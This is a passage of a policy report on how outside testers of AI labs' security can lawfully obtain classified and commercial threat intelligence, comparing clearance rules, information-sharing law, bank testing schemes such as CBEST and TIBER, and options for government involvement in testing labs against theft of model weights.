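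American rules are stricter for foreign nationals, who are common among AI researchers and security testers. Naturalised citizens are eligible for an ordinary clearance, but green card holders aren't. In rare cases, a foreigner with unusual and urgently needed skills can get limited access for a particular government contract. That access never covers Top Secret or intelligence information, so a Canadian tester couldn't use it to read the firmware report or its Secret tearline.

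A British citizen might receive the same intelligence from the British government, if the Americans had shared it and agreed to its use. British and American companies can't arrange this between themselves. *Security Assurances for Cleared Individuals and Facilities*, from DCSA, the American agency that oversees most cleared companies, requires governments to verify foreign facility clearances with each other. Both countries' agencies would also have to agree on what the tester could tell the lab.

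This is awkward for a team of mixed nationality. If two of six testers are foreign nationals, their American colleagues can leave them out of the planning or ask them to run the firmware test without giving a reason. But good testers would probably wonder why they were starting with the Harrier 4.

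## What private threat intelligence can lawfully reach a tester?

A tester doesn't need a security clearance to learn what Mandiant or CrowdStrike knows, because the government doesn't own their findings. The other conditions are the same as for secret intelligence, but contracts and privacy law set most of the limits, which are much tighter for some kinds of information than for others.

| What the firm holds | What usually restricts it | What an outside tester can expect |
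|---|---|---|
| Published reports | Copyright | Everything in them |
| Paid reports, feeds and briefings | Licence terms and handling labels | Most of it, with the right licence |
| Raw telemetry | Customers' contracts, communications privacy law, data protection law | Conclusions drawn from it, but rarely the records |
| Findings from a named victim's network | Confidentiality, sometimes legal privilege | The hackers' methods, without the victim's name |

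Copyright protects the wording of a published report but not the facts in it. A tester can try every technique Mandiant has publicly described and tell the lab's engineers where she found it.

### Whose subscription is it?

Security firms license their paid reports to customers under conditions. As of 2025, CrowdStrike's published standard terms limited a customer to "Internal Use", meaning work on its own information security, and excluded use for anyone else's benefit. But they let a customer's contractors use the products on the customer's behalf.

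Under terms like these, it matters whether the lab or the tester subscribes. If the lab does, a tester it has hired can normally read the reports for that job. If a testing firm subscribes and uses the reports to plan test attacks on ten clients, it is arguably using them for the clients' benefit and would need a licence meant for service providers. The vendor may not want to sell one to a competitor. It is simpler for the lab to subscribe. The lab can then also use its yearly allowance of questions on the tester's behalf, for example to ask how a certain group gets from a stolen laptop to a cloud account.

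When the job ends, the tester usually has to return or delete the vendor's reports, but she will remember the techniques in them. Some confidentiality agreements let people use what they remember and others don't, so a testing firm should check its agreement before it tries the same technique on its next client.

### The Traffic Light Protocol

Firms and agencies also share a lot of threat intelligence in emails, closed mailing lists and calls, often without a detailed licence. They mark it with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. The current version dates from 2022.

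| Label | Who may see the information | Can a lab pass it to an outside tester? |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who received it | No |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need it | No |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, plus the organisation's clients if they need it | Not without asking |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public | Yes |
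| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | Yes |

The Traffic Light Protocol lets recipients share an AMBER report with clients who need it, and defines clients as those who receive security services from an organisation. The lab is the tester's client, so a tester can show it an AMBER report that it needs. A lab that receives the same report has to ask the sender before showing it to the tester, because the tester provides services to the lab rather than receiving them.

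A tester who hears an analyst describe a new method on a RED call can't repeat it to the engineers who would have to fix the vulnerability.

The labels are a convention, not a law. Someone who ignores them is more likely to be removed from the mailing list than taken to court, unless a contract requires them to follow the labels.

### Records about customers and their staff

Privacy law matters most for telemetry, because it records what people did. In the engine maker's case, Microsoft might hold both the email that fooled the clerk and a record of the sergeant logging in with the administrator's password.

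Under the American Stored Communications Act of 1986, a company that provides email to the public generally can't give outsiders the contents of a message unless the sender or a recipient consents or another exception applies. It may give a private company records without contents, such as the time and address of a login, though it can't give them freely to the government. So under this law alone, Microsoft could tell a tester when the sergeant logged in, but would normally need consent to show her the email. Microsoft accepts stricter limits in its contracts with business customers, where it generally promises not to disclose a customer's data unless the customer instructs it to, the contract allows it or the law requires it.

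The engine maker is in northern Europe, so the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation probably also applies. Names, email addresses and often internet addresses count as personal data. Under the regulation, network security is a legitimate reason to use such data, but only as far as strictly necessary. A tester can write a convincing email about an office reorganisation without knowing the clerk's name, and she doesn't need a month of login records for everyone at the company. Sending those records to a tester in the United States would also trigger the EU's rules on exporting personal data.

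A plain description of the sergeant's technique contains no personal data, so none of this stops a firm from explaining how he used the password and packed the drawings into an archive.

### What the victim's lawyers want

Incident responders normally promise to keep a client's affairs secret, but they also want to learn from each case, and their contracts often let them keep some of what they find. CrowdStrike's 2025 terms let the company use "Threat Actor Data" (malicious files, commands, techniques and similar traces of the hackers) for its own purposes, as long as this material didn't identify the customer or include personal data about the customer's people.

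Under a contract like that, the firm could tell a tester how the sergeant's program works. It would first have to remove anything that pointed to the engine maker, such as a server name the hackers had written into the program. It couldn't name the engine maker or hand over the stolen drawings. It also couldn't let the tester watch the captain's team work inside the shipyard's network unless the shipyard agreed.

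Legal privilege can make the victim even more cautious. Privilege lets a company withhold certain communications with its lawyers, and material prepared for a lawsuit, from its opponents in court. A company that expects lawsuits after a break-in often has its lawyers hire the investigators, hoping privilege will cover the investigators' report.

Having a security firm work for a company's lawyers doesn't always keep its report private. In 2019 a hacker stole data on more than 100 million people from the American bank Capital One, and Mandiant investigated for the bank's lawyers. Customers who sued the bank asked for the report. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to hand it over, because Mandiant already had a contract for such work and would probably have written much the same report without a lawsuit. The bank had also given copies to about 50 employees, four regulators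 and an accountant.

After a ruling like that, a careful lawyer will want a short report that few people read. A tester would learn most from the full report on the engine maker, which might describe the sergeant's work hour by hour. But the engine maker has little reason to risk a lawsuit to help an AI lab.

### What the 2015 Act allows

An American law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (separate from the agency CISA, which has the same initials), overrides some of these privacy rules. Its main rules, in the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*, let a company share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" with any other company, "notwithstanding any other provision of law", if the purpose is to protect computers or data from an attack or a security flaw.

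The Act defines a cyber threat indicator as any information necessary to describe or identify things such as hostile scanning, a security flaw, a way of getting past a defence, a way of tricking a user, a command server or the harm an attack did. DHS and DOJ's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024), an official but non-binding explanation of the Act, includes malware, how hackers moved through a network and which kinds of files they opened. So the Act covers the techniques a tester most wants, as well as file fingerprints and internet addresses.

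A defensive measure detects, prevents or limits an attack. Examples include a firewall rule and a pattern that a security product uses to recognise malicious emails. The definition excludes anything that damages another organisation's system or accesses it without permission, so the Act doesn't allow a firm to break into the captain's server in Singapore.

Before sharing an indicator, a firm must remove any personal information that it knows isn't directly related to the threat. DHS and DOJ give the example of a malicious email. A firm can normally share the sender's address, subject line, link and attachment. It should usually remove the recipients' names, but it can say that the hackers wrote to purchasing staff. If the hackers had taken over a purchasing clerk's account and used it to attack other companies, those companies might need the clerk's exact address to block the messages, and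 the firm could then share it.

A firm that follows these rules gets two main protections. If someone sues it for sharing the information, a court must promptly dismiss the case. The sharing also doesn't break antitrust law, even between competitors. Two AI labs could share information about the hackers attacking them, but the exemption doesn't cover exchanging prices, customer lists or competitive plans.

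Under the Act, a firm can almost certainly share threat intelligence with a lab, and very probably with the lab's tester. The Act allows sharing with "any other non-Federal entity", which includes private testing companies, and a test meant to find and fix weaknesses seems clearly to count as protecting a system. A private testing firm in Britain or Canada can receive information too. The tester must protect what she receives against theft. The Act doesn't authorize her to attack the lab's systems, but she already has the lab's permission to do so.

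The Act would also help with the clerk's email because it overrides conflicting federal and state law. Microsoft should therefore be able to share the malicious message with a tester without the clerk's consent, once it has removed her name.

### What the Act leaves out

The Act overrides conflicting laws but preserves contracts, so a firm that has promised the engine maker secrecy is still bound by that promise. Anyone who receives information under the Act must also obey the sender's lawful restrictions, so an AMBER label on an indicator could have legal force that it wouldn't have on an ordinary email.

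Sharing is also voluntary. If a firm tells one lab about a new technique, the Act doesn't give other labs or their testers a right to hear about it.

Raw records often fall outside the Act. DHS and DOJ warn that a hacked computer's full hard drive, or network logs shared in bulk, probably contain much that isn't an indicator. A firm can extract the relevant traces and share those, which is enough for a tester unless she wants to look for something the firm's analysts missed.

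Privilege is a bigger gap. Under the Act, a company doesn't lose legal privilege by giving indicators to the federal government. The Act doesn't extend this protection to sharing with private companies, so a victim's lawyers may be more willing to tell the FBI what happened than to tell a tester.

The Act gives a firm less protection when it shares information with a government tester than with a private one. A firm that shares directly with an American agency gets most of the Act's benefits, but it is usually protected from lawsuits only if it sends the information through the Department of Homeland Security's system. The Act does not cover sharing with foreign governments. Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the British government, so an American firm would have to rely on other law to brief it, though the firm could give a private British tester the same briefing under the Act.

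The Act also says nothing specific about AI. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) notes that its definitions don't explicitly mention edge devices either. This probably matters little for ordinary break-ins, since the definitions cover ways of exploiting security flaws, including those in routers. The definitions are harder to apply to distillation, in which someone trains a model on the answers of a competitor's model. The Act excludes actions that only break the terms of a consumer service, so it may not treat distillation that does nothing worse as a threat. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires. But in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he said that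 Congress should "absolutely" add definitions for things like distillation.

### A law that keeps expiring

The Act expired at the end of September 2025, after ten years. *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) lists the two gaps since then, from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and from 31 January to 3 February 2026. Congress ended each gap with a short extension. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (Brown) reports that the second extension ran to 30 September 2026 and applied retroactively from the original expiry date. A stopgap funding bill then moved the deadline to 11 December 2026. Three days before that deadline, the House introduced another stopgap bill that would extend the Act again, according to *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026).

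Hardly anyone in the dispute objects to the sharing itself. Senator Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, won't accept a long renewal of the Act unless it bars officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. He objects to the agency CISA's past work on disinformation. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accuses him of confusing the agency with the Act, and has sponsored a bill to renew it for ten years without changes.

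The Trump administration also wants a straightforward renewal. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that 35 business groups asked Congress in November to put a ten-year extension in the annual defence bill. Only the House version included one. Paul is due to give up the chair in January, when Democrats take control of the Senate, so a longer renewal may be easier in 2027.

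When the Act lapses, firms lose its protection for new sharing, and the laws it had overridden apply again. Sharing can still be legal, but Microsoft would again need consent or another exception before it showed a tester the clerk's email. The last section of the Act, as printed in the U.S. Code, still protects information that a firm shared before the lapse. A lab can reduce the problem by putting consent to sharing in its own contracts, but it can't consent for the engine maker.

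The lapses seem to have done less harm than people predicted. In August 2025, *The Case for Reauthorizing CISA 2015* (Daniel, 2025) argued for renewal, and its summary warned of "a considerable blow". As late as May 2026, the Congressional Research Service warned that the market for cybersecurity services might collapse without the Act's explicit permissions, though it hadn't collapsed during the six weeks without them in 2025. In October 2026, Daniel told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing.

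That is one person's impression, and the members of his alliance already had arrangements for sharing with one another. Daniel did think the uncertainty had possibly discouraged organisations from starting to share or from sharing more. That matters for AI labs because an intelligence firm that has never briefed a lab's tester would be starting something new, and a cautious lawyer can easily tell it to wait until Congress decides.

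The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, consulted experts from government, industry and universities for *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), published on 20 November. Several named insufficient data sharing as a key challenge, and better sharing of threat information is one of the report's 16 policy options. According to Bureaucracy Times, the experts worried that uncertainty about liability made companies reluctant to share information about AI tools voluntarily. The report apparently didn't mention that the Act was about to expire again.

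### Testers who work for the intelligence firm

A lab can avoid many of these problems by hiring testers from a firm that has its own intelligence. Mandiant sells such tests. Its testers don't need a licence to read their employer's reports, and they can ask the colleague who handled a case for details that published reports often leave out, such as which command the hackers typed next or what they did when it failed.

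Testers at a firm that investigates intrusions can also use a hacking technique before it is made public. Mandiant's investigators must have known for some time before publishing their report how the BRICKSTORM hackers copied virtual machines to get the passwords inside. During that time, a Mandiant tester could have tried the same thing on an AI lab.

A tester who works for Mandiant isn't entitled to read all of the firm's files. Firms usually let only the people working on a case read the client's file, and some clients insist on this. An investigator on the case may be free to explain a technique but not to say where she saw it.

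Keeping a victim's identity secret is harder with AI labs than with banks or hospitals, because there are so few labs. Suppose hackers broke into one lab through a program that divides training among thousands of chips, and only three labs use that program. If a tester at the second lab goes straight to the program and says she has seen this attack work before, the engineers there can infer that the victim was one of the other two labs. The firm may have to leave out the most helpful detail or ask the first lab for permission to share it.

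Ownership creates a more obvious conflict, because Google owns Mandiant and also builds Gemini, which competes with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. A Mandiant team testing OpenAI would learn where the company keeps its model weights, who can reach them and which defences don't work. It might also see unreleased models or plans for the next training run. The Act's antitrust exemption wouldn't cover passing those plans to Google, and the contract would surely forbid it, but OpenAI would still have to trust a competitor's internal information barriers, which it couldn't easily inspect.

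The lab could reduce the risk by keeping all the test records on its own computers and giving the testers a worthless file to steal in place of the weights. The testers would still learn how its defences work, because it would be paying them to find that out.

Google also supplies computing power to Anthropic and owns part of the company. If Mandiant tested Anthropic and found a way in through Google's cloud, its report would embarrass Google and might lose Google business. The testers might report the flaw anyway, and they might get it fixed faster than outsiders could. But Mandiant could agree to leave the cloud out of the test, which would look like an ordinary decision about scope. The hackers who read American officials' email in 2023 used a signing key stolen from Microsoft, so a test that excluded Microsoft would have missed the most important weakness.

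A security firm can be independent of the big AI companies and still have conflicts of interest. A CrowdStrike tester who gets past CrowdStrike's own software at a lab has to report that her employer's product failed. A firm that tests a lab and later investigates a break-in there may have to explain why its testers missed the weakness the intruders used.

A lab can instead hire a testing firm that doesn't sell cloud services, AI models or security products, and give it access to the lab's own threat intelligence subscriptions. These testers would get the techniques described in the paid reports and answers to a few questions, but they would have no colleagues who had spent four months inside a victim's network with the same hackers.

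## Could AI labs be tested as banks are, with intelligence supplied to the testers?

Since 2014, Britain has tested the security of its most important banks through a scheme called CBEST. One outside company uses intelligence to work out who is likely to attack a bank and how, another attacks the bank's live systems in the same way, and the regulator watches both. When CBEST launched, the plan was to combine "the best available threat intelligence from government and elsewhere", according to ITPro's *Bank of England unveils cyber security framework*. Most of the intelligence now seems to come from outside government.

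### From the regulator's letter to the repairs

A CBEST test usually starts with a letter from the regulator. According to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, a bank can also ask for a test, and the regulator can request one after an incident. The bank chooses a small control group to manage the test and tells nobody else, not even the security staff who are supposed to notice the attack. The regulator and the control group then agree which services matter most, which systems support them, and what the testers should try to do to each system.

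The Bank of England's 2024 *CBEST Implementation Guide* allows about ten weeks for the intelligence work. The intelligence company writes two reports. One describes the bank as an attacker would see it from outside, including exposed servers and leaked documents. The other describes the groups most likely to attack the bank and turns their known methods into scenarios. The bank explains how its systems work, which real attackers might spend months finding out, sometimes by methods the intelligence company could not legally use.

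The testers comment on the drafts, receive both reports and turn the scenarios into a plan of attack. The regulator has at least a week to read the reports before everyone meets for three hours to discuss them and the plan. The testing phase takes about 14 weeks, including the final planning and the review of the results. If the testers get stuck, the bank can give them a "leg-up", such as a working account, so they still have time to test the defences further in. The intelligence company stays available throughout and adds anything new it learns.

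After the test, the bank gets a detailed report. The regulator gets a version without staff names, server names or the commands the testers typed, and then tracks the bank's repairs for six months to a year or longer. Other financial firms see only an anonymized summary of many tests.

### GCHQ's shrinking part

GCHQ used to do much more. Under the Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* (2016), it reviewed the two draft reports "where required", which seems to have meant mainly for banks classed as critical national infrastructure. The review took about three weeks. GCHQ sent comments to the intelligence company, then presented its own findings at the meeting, with the testers in the room. The company had to address GCHQ's comments before the reports were final.

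This is a rare public example of an intelligence agency helping to plan an attack on a private company's systems for that company's benefit. It doesn't show that GCHQ gave the testers any secrets, but an agency can improve a report without doing so. For example, it could tell the intelligence company that the report underrated a certain group, without explaining how it knew.

In the 2024 edition, the regulator does the reviewing, and the NCSC, which is part of GCHQ, has a smaller role. The NCSC runs a free warning service that draws on some information unavailable elsewhere, and the regulator checks that the bank has signed up for it. The NCSC also contributes to the anonymous summary and may advise the regulator privately.

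GCHQ's limited time may be one reason for the change. In 2016 the Bank of England listed GCHQ's availability among the things that could affect the timetable. The tests still became slower, taking six to seven months on average in 2016 and nine to twelve in 2024.

### The European version

The Dutch central bank learned from CBEST and started its own scheme, TIBER, in 2016. It tried to make the tests less threatening, according to *Lessons Learned and Evolving Practices of the TIBER Framework for Resilience Testing* (Hielkema and Kleijmeer, 2019). Banks joined voluntarily, and the central bank kept its supervisors out of the tests because a bank that feared immediate punishment might not agree to a daring test. Supervisors received a summary and could read the details only at the tested bank's offices. Banks shared lessons in person, not in writing, at small confidential meetings where each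 speaker decided on the spot how much to reveal.

The early tests also led the Dutch team to start organising one general threat overview centrally, so that banks no longer paid for a new one each time. Another result was "Scenario X", in which testers can use methods that nobody has seen yet but that seem likely in future.

The European Central Bank (ECB) adopted a common version for the EU in 2018. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) recommends a threat overview for each country's financial sector and suggests that the national intelligence agency check it "if possible". An agency that checks the overview can influence many tests without reading a report about any particular bank.

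The law now requires important financial firms to undergo testing. The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025) summarises the rules for the largest banks, which must have a test at least every three years, with the ECB as the responsible authority. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) requires at least 12 weeks of active attack, and a public authority must approve both the intelligence report and the testers' plan. The bank chooses at least three scenarios, and no more than one can be speculative.

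| | CBEST in 2016 | CBEST in 2024 | EU rules in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the threat report? | An outside intelligence company | An outside intelligence company | An outside intelligence company |
| Who checks it? | The regulator and, where required, GCHQ | The regulator | A public authority for the financial sector |
| What does an intelligence agency add? | Comments on the drafts and its own findings | Warnings to banks and comments on the yearly summary | Possibly a check of the national overview |

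Under a European rule, if several banks share a technology supplier and hold a "pooled" test, at least one scenario must include the supplier's systems. AI labs that rent computers from the same cloud company could also hold pooled tests, and this rule would be especially useful for them because it would prevent anyone from leaving the cloud out of the test.

### What the bank tests find

The best published evidence is the Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic*, which covers 13 tests. The testers most often imitated capable state hackers, organised criminals and malicious insiders. They succeeded with 469 tactics, an average of 36 per test.

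Most of the weaknesses were ordinary. Banks had left systems unpatched, and staff kept passwords in spreadsheets or open shared folders. Some help desks barely checked who was calling. Once inside, testers could often move around because the bank hadn't separated its important systems from the rest, and poorly tuned monitoring missed them. Meanwhile, the banks had rated their own threat intelligence above target in every category.

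The report doesn't count failed attempts, so the 469 successes can't be turned into a success rate. It also doesn't compare these testers with others who had no intelligence reports. A good tester who knew nothing about state hackers would surely look for passwords in shared folders too. The findings are therefore strong evidence for testing banks but weak evidence that the intelligence improved the tests. Even the NCSC's comments in the report rely on well-known examples such as Volt Typhoon and WannaCry.

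Outsiders can at least read these findings. The FCA, a British financial regulator, said when it released an earlier edition that it was publishing the yearly report in full for the first time.

### What exists for AI labs

Several public and industry bodies work on the security of advanced AI, but none of them is publicly known to run tests like these on a lab's own defences.

| Body | What it mainly does | Does it test a lab's own security? | Could it pass on secret intelligence? |
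|---|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Tests models for dangerous abilities | Not publicly | Only if the agency that controls the secret agrees |
| NSA's AI Security Center | Advises on protecting AI systems | Not publicly | Yes, to cleared people |
| UK AI Security Institute, with the NCSC | The institute tests models and their safeguards, and the NCSC advises on security | Not publicly | Yes, through the NCSC, to vetted people |
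| Planned US information-sharing centre for AI | Would circulate warnings about threats | That isn't its stated purpose | Possibly, through the agencies behind it |
| Frontier Model Forum | Lets AI companies share information | No | It has none of its own |

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, according to ExecutiveGov (2026). NIST (2026) announced that month that new agreements with developers support testing in classified environments and that experts from across government can take part. So CAISI has a place to use secret information, but it studies what models can do there. A test of whether a model can help someone hack a power company doesn't show whether state hackers could steal the model.

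CAISI's work may give state hackers another target. Developers often supply it with models whose safeguards they have weakened or removed, so that its staff can see what the models can do. A hacking group that found a lab too hard to break into might try the government's testers instead.

The White House's newer voluntary tests also focus on the hacking abilities of the most advanced American models. The Trump administration settled the details in August 2026, according to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026). It still hadn't released the framework a month later, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

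The NSA set up its AI Security Center in 2023, inside its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which already exchanged information with companies. Of the bodies listed, it has the most direct access to signals intelligence. Its public work has mostly been guidance, such as advice on deploying AI systems safely. In December 2026 the NSA said it was helping labs defend themselves, which suggests that it does more in private, but "helping" could mean anything from a briefing to a full test.

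Britain's AI Security Institute has tested models and tried to get around their safeguards. The NCSC, part of the same government, could give vetted staff intelligence about state hackers, so together the two have most of what a government testing team would need. But most of the leading labs are American, and the institute has no general power to make them open their networks to it.

The American government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an information-sharing centre for AI, led by the Department of Homeland Security. Similar centres already serve banks and other industries. The AI centre could quickly spread a warning about a new technique, but its stated purpose is to share threat information across critical infrastructure, not to test anyone.

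Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023. Its members agreed in 2025 to share information about flaws, threats and worrying abilities of their models. Confidential meetings like those of the Dutch banks might suit the forum well, because a lab's head of security could describe a break-in to people at other labs without writing it down.

The EU comes a bit closer to requiring tests. Its voluntary code of practice for makers of general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, includes outside security reviews and regular attempts to break in. The code doesn't give the testers an intelligence report or put a public authority in charge of those attempts.

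### What the labs asked for

In March 2025 Anthropic asked the White House for classified and unclassified channels through which the leading labs and the intelligence agencies could share threat intelligence. It also asked for faster security clearances for people in the industry. OpenAI had asked the government to brief AI companies on threats to them in its economic blueprint, published two months earlier.

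These requests were mainly for warnings. A lab with a classified channel might learn that a certain group was trying to break in, while the testers it hired still worked from public reports. To use the channel for testing, an agency would have to include the testers, or at least someone who could correct their plan.

The idea that labs need government help goes back at least to May 2024, when Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues published *Securing AI Model Weights* for RAND, an American research institute. They described 38 ways to attack model weights and five levels of security. A lab at the fourth level could probably stop most ordinary operations by the best state hackers, and one at the fifth could plausibly stop most of their top-priority operations. They thought a lab would probably need help from the national security community to reach the fifth level. They also urged labs to hire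 advanced outside testers able to imitate the relevant attackers realistically.

Labs and members of Congress accepted much of RAND's reasoning within about a year. Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 used RAND's levels to set its security goals. When Anthropic strengthened its protections in May 2025, it excluded the most sophisticated state attackers from the threats they were meant to stop. The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, introduced in Congress in June 2025, proposed that the NSA's AI Security Center write a guide to protecting advanced AI from theft. The guide would identify any levels of security that needed substantial government involvement, but it would not replace testing.

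### Why a lab isn't quite like a bank

A bank test involves far less work than a serious state operation. RAND imagined the attackers that a lab at the fourth level should stop as the equivalent of 100 skilled people working for a year on one target, or about 5,200 weeks of one person's work. The EU rules require at least three testers and 12 weeks of active attack, or 36 weeks of one person's work. The state operation is about 144 times that minimum, and the attackers at the fifth level are far stronger.

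Bank tests also tend to imitate attackers with aims other than stealing a model. The simulated attackers in the 2025 CBEST tests mostly wanted money or disruption, while a group after model weights would probably want to copy a very large file unnoticed. A model with 500 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up a terabyte. A thief with 12 weeks could send it out at about 1.1 megabits per second, roughly what a video call uses. A tester who takes a dummy file of that size in one night hasn't checked whether the lab would notice a slow theft.

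Publishing results without revealing which lab they came from is also harder, because there are so few labs. The 2025 summary combined findings from 13 financial firms, and the industry has many more.

AI labs also have no regulator overseeing their tests as the Bank of England oversees those of banks, so a tester who suspects a lab of undermining a test can complain only to the lab, which is paying her. The British guide tells testing companies to report a bank to the regulator if they suspect that it kept vulnerable systems out of the test or warned its security staff. In the EU, the authority's test manager can refuse to recognise a test that a bank didn't take seriously.

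### Four ways to arrange it

Suppose the NSA knows that the captain's team hides a program in the firmware of the Harrier 4 server, and a lab wants to find out whether it could withstand an attack by the team. The government could test the lab, or a private firm with cleared staff could. The lab could also use uncleared testers with commercial intelligence, with or without an agency reviewing their plan.

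| Arrangement | Realism | Secrecy | Independence | What the public could learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government testers | Highest, if the agencies share what they know | Few people need the secret, but the testers' choices may reveal it | Independent of the lab but not of the government | Probably little |
| Cleared private testers | Nearly as high | More people know the secret | The lab pays and an agency controls the access | Little, and only after an agency checks it |
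| Uncleared testers with commercial intelligence | Good for methods that firms have found | No state secrets at risk | Depends on who sets the scope | The most |
| Uncleared testers, with an agency reviewing the plan | Better, if the agency comments frankly | A small risk from each comment | The testers stay private | Nearly as much |

Government testers could go straight to the Harrier 4s, and the government wouldn't have to clear a private company first. As a precedent, CISA has attacked the networks of critical infrastructure organisations at their request and published anonymous accounts. In a test it described in November 2024, its team got in through a hidden program left behind by another company's security test. So government testing doesn't have to be completely secret, though CISA would have to be more careful if its method came from an intercepted message.

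A lab might still hesitate to let government testers in. The government is a customer of some labs and might regulate them, and its testers could come across unreleased models. The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it breaks into foreign computers and may want to keep using a flaw that the lab needs to fix. Officials have a process for deciding whether to disclose such flaws, but the lab wouldn't take part in it.

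Cleared private testers reduce some of these worries, since the lab can choose the firm and limit by contract what the government learns. But the clearances take months, and the testers may be unable to explain why the Harrier 4s matter. If a lab tested this way announced that it had passed, outsiders would have to trust the lab, the testers and the agency without seeing what the test involved. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that AI's high-stakes outputs shouldn't rest entirely on "institutional faith", and the same objection applies to a secret security certificate.

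Uncleared testers could start in weeks, include foreign nationals and explain as much of their work as their intelligence suppliers allowed. They might never think of the Harrier 4, or they might test server firmware anyway because researchers have published attacks on it. British banks have roughly this arrangement now, except that a regulator oversees their tests. A lab using it would need somebody else to approve the scope, because otherwise the lab could leave out its weakest systems.

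The last arrangement resembles what GCHQ did for banks in 2016. The NSA reads the uncleared testers' plan, sees that it doesn't mention firmware, and adds a firmware test. To protect its source, it could also add four other sensible tests. Even if everyone knows that one of the five reflects a secret, each has only a 20% chance of being the one. The lab pays for four tests it might not otherwise have run, but they may well find something too.

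A bigger problem is that the agency might know the plan misses an important method but stay silent because it believes any comment would endanger its source. The lab could then mistake this silence for approval. The agency should therefore never certify a plan, and the lab should never advertise that the agency has seen it.

Even so, this seems the best arrangement for regular use. Most of the work stays with people who can explain their findings to the lab's engineers, and the agency needs few staff. If it spent three weeks on each plan, as GCHQ did, reviewing ten labs a year would take one team 30 weeks. Government testers make more sense for an occasional, harder test at a lab that already does well in ordinary ones. In either case, a public body should approve the scope, as in the bank schemes. CAISI has agreements with the developers and could do this, but it would need more authority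 and staff who know how to supervise an attack on a live network.

### Do the testers need secrets at all?

Published techniques may already be enough to test AI labs. Testers get into banks through badly stored passwords and unpatched machines, which they can find without a Top Secret report. If a tester can copy a lab's weights using methods from MITRE's public catalogue, the lab has failed the test, and it should fix those weaknesses before anyone spends months on security clearances.

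That is true of a lab that fails, but a lab that passes has shown only that it can stop the methods its testers knew and had time to try. State hackers may save their best methods for a well-defended target, so secret intelligence becomes more valuable as a lab's ordinary defences improve.

Testers can get around part of this with leg-ups. The lab can give them control of one server's management controller and see whether they can reach the weights from there, so they don't need to know how the captain's team gets into a server's firmware. If the inner defences hold, it matters less which secret method attackers use to get through the outer ones. Scenario X also lets testers try methods that nobody has reported.

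Somebody still has to choose where the testers start. Suppose there are 20 plausible starting points, the lab has time to test three, and the captain's team uses only one of them. If the lab picks at random, it has a 15% chance of including the right one, and a hint from an agency could raise that to nearly 100%. But a test that starts with a leg-up skips the break-in, so it can't show whether anyone at the lab would have noticed the captain's team getting in.
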